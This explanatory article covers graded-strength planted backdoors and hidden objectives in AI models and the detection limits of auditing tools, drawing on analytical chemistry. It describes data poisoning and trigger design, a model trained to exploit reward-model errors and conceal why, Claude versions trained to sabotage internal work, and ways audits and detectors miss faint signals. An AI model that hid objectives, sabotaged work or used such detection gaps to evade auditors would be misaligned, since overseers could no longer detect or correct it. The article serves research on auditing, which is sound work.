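# Graded-strength planted signals and the detection limits of auditing and interpretability tools

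## Planted signals and the detectors they test

A planted signal is a behaviour, backdoor or objective that researchers deliberately train into an AI model to test a detector, which is any tool or procedure, automated or human, for deciding whether a model or dataset contains something hidden. Ordinary models are poor test material because nobody knows what they contain. If an auditor finds nothing in a commercial chatbot, the chatbot may be clean or the auditor may have missed something, and there is no known answer to check against. With a planted signal, researchers know the answer in advance. The simplest test plants one signal at one strength and checks whether the detector finds it. A graded test plants the signal at several strengths, from blatant to barely present, to identify the weakest one that the detector still finds reliably.

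### Backdoors, triggers and model organisms

Researchers usually plant a signal by fine-tuning a language model. The model has already learned from a very large body of text, and fine-tuning continues its training on a much smaller set of chosen examples. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) describes the common case of instruction fine-tuning, where each example pairs an instruction with a response, from tasks such as summarization and question answering. In data poisoning, an attacker adds examples to that set to change what the model learns. This can create a backdoor, which makes the model produce a chosen output when a particular condition, called the trigger, is met, while it behaves normally on ordinary inputs. The trigger may be an odd word or string, but in the broad sense it can be any condition on the input, including a topic or a whole task. In some of the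 models that Sun and colleagues built, the trigger is a request for a short creative verse, and the model includes one particular animal or place name in the verse it writes.

Many planted behaviours are deliberately harmless. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to favour Italian dishes when a conversation turns to food. Someone who asks such a model for a dinner idea might get a risotto and notice nothing unusual, and someone who asks about tax law gets an ordinary answer. They also planted a fixation on submarines in military contexts and a set of eight false facts about baking cakes. To check that the behaviours were confined to their intended contexts, they tested the models on prompts without the trigger. The trained models showed the planted behaviour 0.14% of the time on average, compared with 0.02% for models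 without the training.

A model organism, a term borrowed from biology, is a model trained to carry a planted signal for study. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, ask experimenters to measure how often the target behaviour occurs both on prompts that contain the trigger and on prompts with the trigger removed. If the target behaviour is recommending pasta, a model that does so in answer to every question would do well on the first measurement, even though it has not learned to make the behaviour depend on the trigger.

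### What a detector can see

A black-box detector uses only a model's inputs and outputs. A white-box detector also uses the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and its activations, the intermediate values it computes while producing an answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compared tools of both kinds on 56 models with 14 different planted behaviours. An auditor with black-box access can chat with the model, write the start of its reply and let it finish, or have it write the user's next message. The white-box tools included sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features that people can interpret; the logit lens, which translates intermediate activations into words; and activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe another model's activations in plain English.

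Much of the current practice of testing auditors this way goes back to a blind auditing game described in Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks et al., 2025). In ordinary chatbot training, a reward model, an AI trained to imitate human judgement, scores the chatbot's answers, and training pushes the chatbot towards answers that score well. A "red" team invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as overrating any recipe that contains chocolate. It taught Claude 3.5 Haiku about these errors, trained it to exploit 47 of them, and trained it never to reveal why. The model also exploited errors that its training had not rewarded, so the red team concluded that it had acquired a general objective of scoring well with reward models. Four "blue" teams, who knew none of this, then investigated with varying access to the model and its data. The three teams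 that could search a sample of the training data all found the objective, and in the best-performing team a single researcher took 90 minutes to reach the documents that revealed it. The fourth team, which had no access to the data, failed. Anthropic advises against strong conclusions from four teams, and points out that a real defect may have no small set of documents that explains it. In a comment on the paper's forum version, one of its authors adds that the training data openly discussed AIs with this objective, which plausibly helped every technique the auditors tried.

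Unlike a detector that examines a finished model, one that searches a dataset for suspicious training examples needs the data, which people who download a released model often do not get. If it judges each example alone, it can also underestimate the effect of a mixture. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that a small set of poisoned examples can fail to produce a backdoor by itself and yet produce a reliable one when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format. In their account, the trigger stands out as the feature that goes with the bad behaviour only by contrast with the clean examples.

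Sun and colleagues' detection method works on a finished model and needs no data. Their auditor has black-box access to the fine-tuned model and its base model, plus a list of 141 candidate tasks.

1. The auditor gives both models the same text and compares the probabilities that each assigns to the next token (a word or piece of a word). The measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions agree and grows as they part. The three tasks with the largest average divergence go onto a shortlist.
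2. Harmless fine-tuning also shifts these probabilities, so the auditor then samples responses to the shortlisted tasks from both models and searches for strings that recur in the fine-tuned model's responses and never occur in the base model's. If one such string turns up in at least 60% of the responses to a task, the auditor declares the model poisoned.

### Hits, false alarms and the area under the curve

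Every detector that produces a score needs a threshold, such as the 60% in the last step. To judge a threshold, an experimenter needs both model organisms and blanks, which are models trained in the same way but without the planted signal. Suppose a laboratory runs a detector on 50 of each.

| | Detector flags the model | Detector passes the model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model carries a planted signal | 40 (true positives, TP) | 10 (false negatives, FN) | 50 |
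| Model is a blank | 5 (false positives, FP) | 45 (true negatives, TN) | 50 |

The true-positive rate is the share of planted models that the detector flags, TP ÷ (TP + FN), here 40 out of 50, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of blanks that it flags, FP ÷ (FP + TN), here 5 out of 50, or 10%. Neither rate means much alone, since a detector that flagged every model would have a true-positive rate of 100%.

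Raising the threshold lowers both rates or leaves them unchanged. Plotting the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate at every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under the curve (AUC) summarizes it in one number, which is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing. The AUC also equals the probability that a randomly chosen planted model scores higher than a randomly chosen blank. For example, if three planted models score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and three blanks score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the planted model scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

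The AUC can be computed without choosing a threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing tools. But it gives weight to thresholds that no auditor would use, such as one that flags half of all clean models. Two tools with the same AUC can have very different detection rates at a false-positive rate of 1%.

### Two meanings of "sensitivity"

Medical writers use "sensitivity" for two different measures, which Bustin (2024) distinguishes for COVID-19 PCR tests in *RT-qPCR Testing and Performance Metrics in the COVID-19 Era*. Diagnostic sensitivity is the true-positive rate, TP ÷ (TP + FN), or the share of infected people who test positive. Analytical sensitivity is the smallest quantity of virus that the test detects consistently, which a laboratory establishes by running samples with fewer and fewer target molecules.

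When planted signals vary in strength, a detector's true-positive rate depends on the collection it is tested on as well as on the detector. Suppose that 25 of the 50 planted models in the table carried a blatant signal and 25 a faint one, and that the detector caught all of the blatant ones and 15 of the faint ones. A laboratory that had built only the blatant models would have reported a true-positive rate of 100%, and one that had built only the faint models would have reported 60%.

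Golden, Slater and colleagues (2024), in *Analytical Sensitivity Analysis and Clinical Impact Modeling of Rapigen Rapid Diagnostic Tests*, used the detection limits of malaria strip tests to estimate what share of real infections the tests would detect. They ran the tests on blood with known amounts of parasite protein, fitted a curve to the results, and defined each test's limit of detection as the concentration at which it turns positive with 90% probability. For one parasite enzyme, the limit was 525 picograms per millilitre with the most sensitive product and 5,754 with an established competitor. They then counted how many of 1,001 samples from real infections had protein levels above such limits. Most feverish patients would test positive with either product, but the team predicted that the more sensitive tests would find more infections among people without symptoms. To do the same,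 an auditor of AI models would need a representative collection of hidden behaviours that arose without anyone planting them.

Even then, the conversion can fail. *Lateral Flow Assays for Pathogen Detection*, a review of strip tests, warns that a limit established in a simple buffer solution may not hold in blood or a nasal swab, where other substances interfere. The terminology can also mislead. *Highly Sensitive and Specific SARS-CoV-2 Serological Assay* reserves "analytical sensitivity" for a third property, the change in a device's signal for a given change in the quantity it measures. "Limit of detection" is therefore the safer term for the weakest signal that a tool can reliably find. Graded tests aim to estimate this limit.

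### Three quantities called "strength"

Experimenters have measured the strength of planted signals on at least three scales. One is the amount of poison, expressed as a poison count (the number of training examples that carry the planted signal) or a poisoning rate (their share of the training set). Sun and colleagues added 10, 30 or 50 poisoned examples to 1,000 clean ones, giving rates of 1.0%, 2.9% and 4.8%. This scale is attractive because the experimenter sets the amount exactly, before training starts.

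Expressed strength is how often, or how strongly, the trained model shows the behaviour when the trigger is present. For a backdoor, the usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered inputs that produce the planted output. For a habit such as the taste for Italian food, Szablewski and colleagues use the quirk expression rate (QER), the share of responses to trigger prompts that show the habit. Researchers cannot set these rates directly, and the number of poisoned examples can be a poor predictor of them. *SilentCall (2026)*, a study of backdoors in AI agents that operate software tools, covers 161 training runs and counts a backdoor as installed at an ASR of 90% or more. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached that rate, even when the training set was so small that 750 examples would have been about half of it. Installation became common from about 1,000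 poisoned examples, and near the boundary it depended on the training seed, which fixes a run's random choices. Adding poisoned examples made installation more likely but did not make an installed backdoor stronger.

A label on a released model also doesn't guarantee that the model reliably shows the labelled behaviour. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning (2026)* screened 13 AuditBench organisms against a bar set in advance. The documented behaviour had to appear in more than half of the responses to trigger prompts, and the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for its lead over an unmodified model had to exceed 20 percentage points. Seven of the 13 passed. If a detector finds nothing in one of the other six, the signal may have been barely present.

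Trigger salience, the remaining scale, is how easily an auditor's inputs set off the behaviour. It depends partly on how broad the trigger is. In AuditBench, flattery shows up in many ordinary replies, while a secret geopolitical loyalty may surface only in particular contexts. Salience also depends on what the auditor tries. Sheshadri and colleagues had an AI investigator question the same planted models, sometimes by chat alone and sometimes with added transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor that they ran on a list of preset scenarios. The investigator identified a habit of deferring to users in 17 of 64 runs with chat alone and in 41 with the transcripts. For a behaviour concerning animal welfare, the count fell from 60 with chat alone to 37 with the transcripts.

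A little arithmetic shows why expressed strength and trigger salience need separate measurements. Let *q* be the probability that the model shows the behaviour when the trigger is present, and *s* the share of the auditor's prompts that meet the trigger. If the prompts are independent and the behaviour never appears without its trigger, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* prompts is

1 − (1 − *sq*)ⁿ.

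With *q* at 50% and a trigger that one prompt in five meets, the behaviour is almost certain to appear at least once in 100 prompts. If only one prompt in a hundred meets the trigger, the chance drops to 39%. The chance is also 39% for a behaviour that appears every time its trigger is met, if one prompt in two hundred meets it, so an auditor who only counts sightings cannot distinguish these two cases. The formula does not cover white-box tools, some of which read activations on prompts unrelated to the trigger. Even a good measurement of expressed strength does not determine how easily those tools will detect a behaviour. Szablewski and colleagues tuned most versions of each organism to nearly the same QER and still found large differences in how readily white-box tools revealed the habit.

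How weak can a planted signal be before a given detector stops finding it reliably, at a false-positive rate an auditor can accept? If researchers measure that limit on models they built for the purpose, what can they conclude about a model whose hidden behaviour nobody planted?

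## What one pass or one fail shows

If researchers planted the same signal at strength *s* in many models and ran one detector on all of them, the share it flagged would approach the probability of detection at that strength, *P*(*s*). The detection curve plots *P*(*s*) against *s*, and a planted test at a single strength samples one point on it.

### Floor, rise and ceiling

At strength zero the model is a blank, so the curve starts at the false-positive rate. This is its floor. As the signal gets stronger the curve usually rises in an S shape and levels off at a ceiling. The ceiling can lie well below 100%, since a black-box auditor who never meets the trigger will miss even a blatant behaviour. One way to write this is

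*P*(*s*) = *f* + (*c* − *f*) · *G*(*s*),

where *f* is the floor, *c* is the ceiling, and *G* climbs from 0 at *s* = 0 towards 1. The limit of detection is the smallest *s* at which *P*(*s*) reaches the chosen probability, usually 95%. Uhlig and Gowik (2018), who study tests for microbes, call the plot a power curve and read a 95% or a 50% limit from it.

Food laboratories have measured such curves. In *Collaborative ring trial of two real-time PCR assays*, thirteen laboratories ran a DNA test for pork on samples of known concentration and collected 78 results at each level. All 78 were positive at averages of 20, 10 and 5 copies of the target DNA per tube. The number of positives fell to 72 at 2 copies, 49 at 1 copy, 30 at 0.5 and 7 at 0.1. An average below one means that many tubes contain no copy. The lowest level tested that met the 95% standard was 5 copies, while the limit estimated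 from a statistical model of the results was 3.1 copies for a typical laboratory. *Validation of a lateral flow assay*, which concerns a toxin in shellfish, also includes samples with none of the toxin, so its curve includes the floor, which is the false-positive rate.

A laboratory that runs only one tube at 1 copy would get a positive result 63% of the time, and two such laboratories would get opposite results 47% of the time. A single pass is therefore weak evidence that the strength lies above the limit. Repeating the test enough times to be sure whether *P*(*s*) is at least 95% would show whether the limit lies at or below *s* or above it. Tests at one strength can't show how far away the limit is. For example, a tool that reliably passes at 5,000 poisoned examples might have a limit of 4,900 or of 50.

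Inferring from a pass that a tool would detect stronger signals also requires assuming that detection never gets worse as signal strength increases. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024) planted backdoors in text classifiers and varied how intensively the models trained on the poisoned data. They tested 18 combinations of two datasets, three kinds of trigger and three detectors. In 12 of them, both lighter and heavier training than the default made the backdoors harder to detect. A detector can therefore pass at the default strength and fail on a stronger signal.

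### How a test overstates a tool

The simplest way to overstate a tool is to test it on a planted signal far stronger than the range over which its detection rate rises. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) examined 33 model organisms of a kind researchers commonly use, each fine-tuned on a narrow subject. They fed random web text to each model before and after fine-tuning and averaged the difference in activations over the first few tokens. The difference pointed to the planted subject even though the text was unrelated to it. For a model trained on false baking facts, translating the difference into words produced culinary terms.

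An AI investigator with these clues and five chances to question the models identified the broad subject for 91% of the organisms. An investigator with chat access alone and 50 chances managed 39%. The team then retrained three small models on the same 40,000 documents of false facts, mixed with an equal amount of unrelated text. No investigator now averaged more than 2 on the five-point scale, where 2 is the grade for naming the broad subject. The mixing also weakened the models' belief in the false facts, severely in one model but much less in the other two, so a failure to learn does not fully explain why the clues faded. Minder and colleagues call the original traces "artificially strong" compared with what realistic training would leave. The 91% is accurate for those organisms, but it was measured on strong traces, which are easier to detect.

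A test also overstates a tool's ability if the experimenter's inputs already contain the trigger. Sun and colleagues' auditor normally has to find the poisoned task in a list, but they also ran the second stage of their method with the right task supplied. It then caught 77 of 108 poisoned models, with no false alarms in 430 clean evaluations. When the auditor had to find the task itself, it named the right one for at most 65 of 108. The thresholds in the two tests may differ, so the missing trigger may not explain the whole gap. But an auditor examining a suspicious model in practice also has to find the task without help.

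The third source of inflation is tuning the threshold on the same signal used for the test. Suppose the blanks score up to 0.65 and the one planted model scores 0.71. A threshold of 0.68 separates them perfectly, but an experimenter who picked it after seeing the scores has learned only that 0.71 is the highest score. Detectors that learn from examples carry the same risk, though less obviously. One detector that Yan and colleagues tested was a classifier trained on the weight statistics of 100 models, half of them backdoored, all built with default settings. On a hate-speech dataset, it flagged every backdoored model with default training, but changing the training intensity was enough to reduce its detection rate to zero.

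### How a test understates a tool

A tool will mostly fail to find a planted signal below its detection limit, however well it detects stronger ones. It will also mostly fail if the signal never took hold in training, because there is no behaviour to find. An experimenter who records only the amount of poisoned data cannot tell these two cases apart.

A needlessly strict threshold has a similar effect. Sun and colleagues normally use a threshold of 60%, but they also recomputed their results for thresholds from 50% to 80%. Raising the threshold across that range cut correct reports by about half, from 65 to 30 of the 108 poisoned models in one model family and from 65 to 37 of 108 in another, but barely changed the number of false alarms. At every threshold, their method flagged the same one of the 30 clean models in the main set and between one and three of the 48 in a further set.

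When given the right task, the method missed only weakly expressed backdoors. It raised no false alarms and detected all 53 models with an attack success rate of 60% or more, but only 24 of the 55 with lower rates. Its AUC for those 55 models was still 0.966.

### Ten out of ten, and none out of thirty

Even at a single strength, a handful of trials leaves *P*(*s*) uncertain. Suppose a detector passes *n* independent trials out of *n*. The lowest true rate still compatible with this, at one-sided 95% confidence, is the rate *p* at which such a perfect run would happen 5% of the time:

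*p*ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 0.05^(1/*n*).

If a detector passes ten trials out of ten, the 95% lower bound on its detection rate is 0.741. A detector that misses a quarter of all models at that signal strength would still pass all ten trials about once in every 18 series. For zero detections in *n* trials, the corresponding upper bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is 9.5% for *n* = 30. A tool that raises no false alarms on 30 models with no planted signal could therefore still raise one on nearly a tenth of such models.

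| Trials | Lowest compatible rate if all are detections | Highest compatible rate if none are |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 95% |
| 3 | 37% | 63% |
| 10 | 74% | 26% |
| 30 | 90.5% | 9.5% |

As the first row shows, a single pass excludes only true rates below 5%, and a single fail excludes only those above 95%. By the same measure, the pork test's results support its 95% limit, because 78 positives in 78 give a lower bound of 96% if results from the same laboratory count as independent. *An Improved POD Model for Fast Semi-Quantitative Analysis of Carbendazim in Fruit*, a study of pesticide residues, uses two-sided 95% intervals, which are a little wider. When every test is positive, its formula for the lower bound is *n* ÷ (*n* + 3.84), which gives 72% for ten out of ten. When none is positive, its formula for the upper bound is 3.84 ÷ (*n* + 3.84), which gives 11% for none out of thirty.

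Scores across different behaviours need even more careful interpretation. Anthropic's *building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an auditing agent uncovered 7 of 10 behaviours implanted in test models. If the ten were a random sample of comparable behaviours, the lower bound on the agent's success rate would be 39%. But each behaviour has its own detection curve, and training any of them more strongly or weakly could change the count.

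### When the better tool depends on the strength

The ranking of two detectors can reverse as the signal gets stronger. The table gives the detection curves of two invented tools, with signal strength measured as a poison count. Both tools have a false-positive rate of 2%.

| Poisoned examples | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 10% | 2% |
| 30 | 41% | 3% |
| 100 | 74% | 51% |
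| 300 | 79% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 80% | 100% |

Detector A starts responding at fewer poisoned examples than B but levels off at 80%, perhaps because it cannot detect one kind of trigger at any strength. B stays near its floor for longer, then climbs steeply and overtakes A at about 133 examples. A laboratory that tested both tools at 30 examples would recommend A, and one that tested them at 300 would recommend B, even though both had measured correctly. Published 95% limits are not enough to choose between the tools either. B's limit is about 208 examples, while A has none because it never reaches 95%, yet A is better at detecting faint signals.

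Real detectors differ in how steeply they respond. *Distilling Cognitive Backdoor Patterns within an Image* (2023) compares methods that search a set of training images for poisoned ones, at five poisoning rates from 1% to 10%. Three methods were quite sensitive to the rate and another was fairly stable. The paper's own method stayed effective across the range, apart from a slight drop on four attacks at rates above 5%. In plant pathology, *Data processing of qualitative results from an interlaboratory comparison* compares two tests by subtracting one detection probability from the other at a stated concentration. It treats the difference as significant only if its confidence interval excludes zero, and the result applies only to that concentration.

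### The same detectors at two poisoning rates

*Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (Yang, Miller and Kesidis, 2025) reports results for two detectors at a low and a high poisoning rate. The paper studies image classifiers, where a backdoor makes the model assign any picture containing the trigger to one target class. It starts from an existing detector, MMBD. For each class, MMBD searches for the input that maximizes the margin, the gap between that class's score and the next highest. If one class reaches an exceptionally large margin, MMBD flags it as the target of a backdoor.

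A faint trigger may add too little to the margin to stand out, and some classes have large margins naturally because they are easy to recognize. Class subspace orthogonalization (CSO) is meant to remove this natural part. The argument is exact for a linear classifier, where the score of an input **y** for class *k* is **w**ₖ · **y** and the weights **w**ₖ of a clean class are a weighted sum of that class's training examples. If the detector considers only inputs of length 1 at right angles to all those examples, a clean class always scores zero. The target class scores above zero because its weights also contain a contribution from examples with the trigger, and the part of that contribution outside the space of the clean examples remains. Deep networks are not linear, so MMBD-CSO replaces the strict condition with a penalty on internal features that resemble those of clean images of the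 class. It needs about ten such images per class.

To make detection hard, Yang and colleagues chose for each attack the lowest poisoning rate that still produced an attack success rate of about 90%. Their detection rates were far below those in the papers that introduced the detectors. UNICORN had a published detection rate of 95% against a simple patch trigger at 5% poisoning, but reached 54% at 0.1%. BTI-DBF fell from a published 100% to 72%. Yang and colleagues attribute the gap to the much higher poisoning rates in the original papers.

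Papers differ in more than the poisoning rate, so the team's own repetition at a higher rate is better evidence than a comparison between papers. They raised the rate to 10% for four attacks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and ran MMBD and MMBD-CSO again. The attacks were WaNet, which warps the image slightly; IAD, which varies its pattern from image to image; LC, which leaves the labels of the poisoned images correct; and Bpp, which reduces the number of colour levels.

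| Attack | Low rate | MMBD, low rate | MMBD, 10% | MMBD-CSO, low rate | MMBD-CSO, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaNet | 5% | 90% | 98% | 88% | 96% |
| IAD | 5% | 76% | 88% | 84% | 96% |
| LC | 5% | 30% | 78% | 76% | 100% |
| Bpp | 1% | 0% | 66% | 36% | 88% |

At both rates, MMBD leads by two points on WaNet and MMBD-CSO leads on the other three attacks. But MMBD-CSO's lead shrinks from 46 points to 22 on LC and from 36 to 22 on Bpp. MMBD would look like a fair detector of Bpp to someone with only the 10% results, but useless to someone with only the low-rate results. LC also moves from the third easiest attack for MMBD-CSO at the low rate to the easiest at 10%.

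Each percentage comes from 50 trials, but these cover only ten backdoored models, each examined five times with different random starting points. If MMBD-CSO's 50 passes on LC were independent, the lower bound on its detection rate would be 94%. Counting only the ten models gives a more cautious bound of 74%. The two-point lead on WaNet is a difference of one trial in 50. On clean models, MMBD raised a false alarm in 14% of trials and MMBD-CSO in 4%, so the gains from CSO did not come with more false alarms.

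Thresholds and backdoor design also mattered in these experiments. BTI-DBF has no rule for declaring a model clean, so the team added one and tried it at two settings. Against the patch trigger, the stricter setting cut detection from 72% to 12% and still flagged 60% of clean models. At a poisoning rate of 5%, MMBD detected WaNet in 90% of models when the trigger redirected every class to the target, but in none when it redirected only one class. A poisoning rate therefore corresponds to a point on the detection curve only for a particular kind of backdoor.

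*CSO-LLM* (2026), which adapts the method to language models, gives the same reason for misses at low poisoning rates. A backdoor can work well even when the mark it leaves on the trained weights is too weak to detect.

### What a single test is good for

Testing a tool at one signal strength takes less work than testing it at several, because each additional strength requires training and checking more models. That extra work isn't worthwhile for a tool that fails on an obvious signal, provided the signal really is obvious and the experimenters have confirmed that the model expresses it.

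In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind at Anthropic. They trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage the company's internal work, without training them to hide it, and added two benign models. Before the audit, they tested the models on tasks not seen in training. All three saboteurs sometimes committed flagrant sabotage, such as destructive actions that no honest mistake could explain, and the benign models never did. An automated auditor then produced about 2,100 transcripts per audit. A human researcher who did not know which model was which had two hours to study the results, and he classified all five models correctly.

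On its own, the automated auditor exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The team had verified the sabotage, so they could rule out a failed planting and look for the fault in the audit. The summaries of individual transcripts had almost always flagged the sabotage, but the auditor lost the evidence when it condensed thousands of summaries into one report and a few average scores. The failure is useful because it shows which step needs repair.

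It is harder to draw conclusions from the success. Three detections in three attempts are compatible with a true detection rate as low as 37%, and zero false alarms on two benign models are compatible with a false-positive rate as high as 78%. The result also depended on which benign models were used for comparison. Both misbehaved more than the production version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the average scores of two of the three saboteurs looked ordinary. Treutlein and colleagues report that the automated auditor would have succeeded on its own if the comparison had been with the production model. The saboteurs also misbehaved on some coding tasks unrelated to Anthropic, which gave the auditor more chances to catch them.

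The argument for relying on a single test therefore holds when a tool fails on a strong, verified signal. It does not hold when a pass on that signal is used as evidence about fainter ones, and Treutlein and colleagues don't claim that it does. They say tests are still needed on saboteurs that merely underperform, that hide their aims or that recognize an audit. The argument also doesn't support comparing two tools on one test, because their detection curves may cross at another signal strength. FDA's *Appendix A* (2006) advises finding the detection limit of a yes-or-no test for microbes in food by using samples contaminated above and below the expected limit. For an auditing tool, that means using at least one signal strong enough that the tool should find it and one faint enough that the tool should miss it.

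## Detection limits in analytical chemistry and their translation to models

Chemists took decades to agree on what "detection limit" means. The term is hard to define because instruments can give positive readings even when the substance is absent. A radiation counter registers background counts with no source in front of it, and a blood analyser may return a small positive number for blood that contains none of the drug it measures. These readings vary from one run to the next, so a low reading can come from a trace of the substance or from none at all.

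In 1968, Lloyd Currie, a chemist at what is now the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compared eight common methods of calculating a detection limit. He applied each to the same simple measurement, a ten-minute count of a radioactive source against a known background. The largest result was nearly 1,000 times the smallest, according to NIST's *Limits for Qualitative Detection and Quantitative Determination*. Chemists were using the same terms for the amount an instrument can detect and for the much larger amount it can measure accurately.

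### Currie's three levels

Currie defined three levels. In the formulas below, σ is the standard deviation (SD) of the blank's readings, and a signal is the amount by which a reading exceeds the blank's average.

- The critical level is the threshold for judging a single reading. If errors follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), a blank exceeds 1.645σ only 5% of the time. A chemist who accepts 5% false positives calls any higher reading a detection.
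- The detection limit is the true signal a sample needs for the chemist to detect it with a stated probability. For 95%, it is 3.29σ.
- The determination limit is the signal at which the chemist can also report a size. Currie put it at 10σ, where the standard deviation is a tenth of the signal.

The detection limit is higher than the critical level because it accounts for missed samples as well as false alarms. If a sample's average signal lies exactly at the critical level and the errors are symmetric, half of its readings fall below that level, so the chemist misses the sample half the time. To cut the misses to 5%, the average has to lie another 1.645σ above the critical level, which puts the detection limit at 2 × 1.645σ = 3.29σ.

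These multiples hold if weak samples vary as much as blanks do and the chemist knows the blank's average well. If the chemist instead subtracts a single blank reading from a single sample reading, the difference includes the noise of both. Its standard deviation is √2 σ, so the three levels rise to 2.33σ, 4.65σ and 14.1σ.

The critical level and the detection limit also have different uses. Chromatography Online's *The Limit of Detection* explains that the detection limit describes a method and helps a chemist choose one in advance. Once the chemist has a reading, whether it counts as a detection depends only on the critical level, so a reading between the critical level and the detection limit is still a detection.

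Currie's scheme becomes simple when the background is exactly zero, as it is in some audits. A single count then shows that something is there, so the critical level is zero. The detection limit is an average of 3 counts, because random counts that average 3 come out as zero about 5% of the time (e⁻³ ≈ 0.05). The same arithmetic applies when an auditor looks for a behaviour that clean models never show. If one prompt in a hundred reveals it, the auditor needs about 300 prompts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

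### Formulas from the clinical laboratory

Medical laboratories call Currie's critical level the limit of blank. Armbruster and Pry (2008), in *Limit of Blank, Limit of Detection and Limit of Quantitation*, give these formulas:

limit of blank = mean of blanks + 1.645 × SD of blanks

limit of detection = limit of blank + 1.645 × SD of a weak sample

If blanks and weak samples vary equally, the clinical formula gives the same limit of detection as Currie's scheme, which is the blank's mean plus 3.29 standard deviations. But the clinical formula requires the laboratory to measure samples that contain a small, known amount of the substance. In an older shortcut, the laboratory measures only a blank, about 20 times, and sets the limit at the mean plus two, three or more standard deviations. Armbruster and Pry repeat an earlier criticism that this "defines only the ability to measure nothing",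 and object that it gives no evidence that a weak sample could be distinguished from a blank.

A definition from IUPAC, the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry, has the same form: the blank's mean plus a chosen multiple of its standard deviation. So does the calibration-slope formula, which *Silicon Nanostructures for Biosensing* (2026) gives as the convention for silicon sensors:

limit of detection = 3σ ÷ *S*.

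Here *S* is the slope of the calibration curve, the rise in the reading per unit of concentration, so dividing by it converts a reading into a concentration. The formula alone does not determine the miss rate, which also depends on the detection threshold. If errors are normal and σ is constant, a laboratory that also uses 3σ as its threshold misses half of the samples at the supposed limit, while one that uses 1.645σ misses about 9%.

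The clinical formulas come from the Clinical and Laboratory Standards Institute (CLSI). CLSI's *Evaluation of Detection Capability for Clinical Laboratory Measurement Procedures* (2012) calls for test makers to collect at least 60 results from blanks and 60 from weak samples with each batch of reagents. The results must cover at least four different blanks and four different weak samples and span at least three days. Armbruster and Pry also describe a direct check, in which a claimed detection limit is too low if more than 5% of the results from samples at that limit fall below the limit of blank.

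CLSI typically uses the same 95% standard for yes-or-no tests, such as the pork test. Many tests for viral genes read zero on nearly every clean sample, so CLSI sets their limit of blank to zero and asks for at least 30 different negative samples to confirm that false positives are rare. The 95% standard uses only the share of positives at each concentration, so it doesn't require a score or a bell curve.

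The limit of quantification is the lowest amount that a laboratory can measure within error goals it has set in advance, so it depends on those goals as well as the test. *Development and preliminary evaluation toward a new tuberculosis treatment monitoring tool* requires a standard deviation of no more than 20% of the measured value. *Development of a candidate reference method*, on three nutrition-related compounds in blood serum, uses ten standard deviations of the blank. CLSI does not let the limit of quantification fall below the limit of detection, because a test misses samples with smaller amounts more than 5% of the time.

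### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. A white-box tool gives each model a score. Scores for clean fine-tuned models average 0.10, with a standard deviation of 0.04, and scores for models with a weak planted habit have a standard deviation of 0.06. The score rises by 0.02 for each percentage point of expressed strength.

1. The limit of blank is 0.10 + 1.645 × 0.04 = 0.166.
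2. The limit of detection is 0.166 + 1.645 × 0.06 = 0.265, still expressed as a score.
3. A score of 0.265 is 0.165 above the blanks' average. Dividing by 0.02 gives a limit of about 8.2 percentage points of expressed strength.

*Standard Operating Procedure to Optimize Resazurin-Based Viability Assays*, a protocol for counting living cells by their fluorescence, includes the same kind of conversion. The laboratory calculates a limit in fluorescence units and uses a calibration curve to convert it to a number of cells.

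An auditor with this tool should flag every model that scores above 0.166. A threshold of 0.265 would nearly eliminate false alarms, but the auditor would miss half of the models at 8.2 points.

Other definitions give different limits for the same data. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, uses "limit of blank" for the mean of the blanks and adds three standard deviations of a weak sample to get the detection limit. The last column of the table shows how often the auditor would miss a model at each limit, with a threshold of 0.166 and a standard deviation of 0.06 at every strength.

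| Rule for the limit | Score | Expressed strength | Models missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit of blank | 0.166 | 3.3 points | 50% |
| Mean of blanks + 2 SD of blanks | 0.18 | 4.0 points | 41% |
| Mean of blanks + 3 SD of blanks, or 3σ ÷ *S* | 0.22 | 6.0 points | 18% |
| Limit of blank + 1.645 SD of weak models | 0.265 | 8.2 points | 5% |
| Mean of blanks + 3 SD of weak models | 0.28 | 9.0 points | 3% |

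A developer could truthfully advertise this tool as detecting habits at 4 points or at 9, depending on the rule used to set the limit, so a published limit means little unless the rule is reported with it.

Measuring the habit's strength takes a stronger signal than detecting it. A standard deviation of 0.06 in the score corresponds to 3 percentage points, which is more than a third of the limit of detection. If the spread stays the same, the limit of quantification is 15 points for a relative error of 20% and 30 points for 10%.

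### From samples to models

The example already uses most of the translation from chemistry to models.

| Analytical chemistry | Tests with planted signals |
|---|---|
| Substance to detect | Planted behaviour |
| Concentration | Strength, on a stated scale |
| Instrument reading | Detector's score |
| Blank sample | Model fine-tuned in the same way without the planted signal |
| Independent replicate | Model trained again with a different training seed |
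| Repeat reading of one sample | Another run of the detector on the same model |
| Sample matrix (the material around the substance) | Base model and training method |
| Calibration curve | Score plotted against strength |

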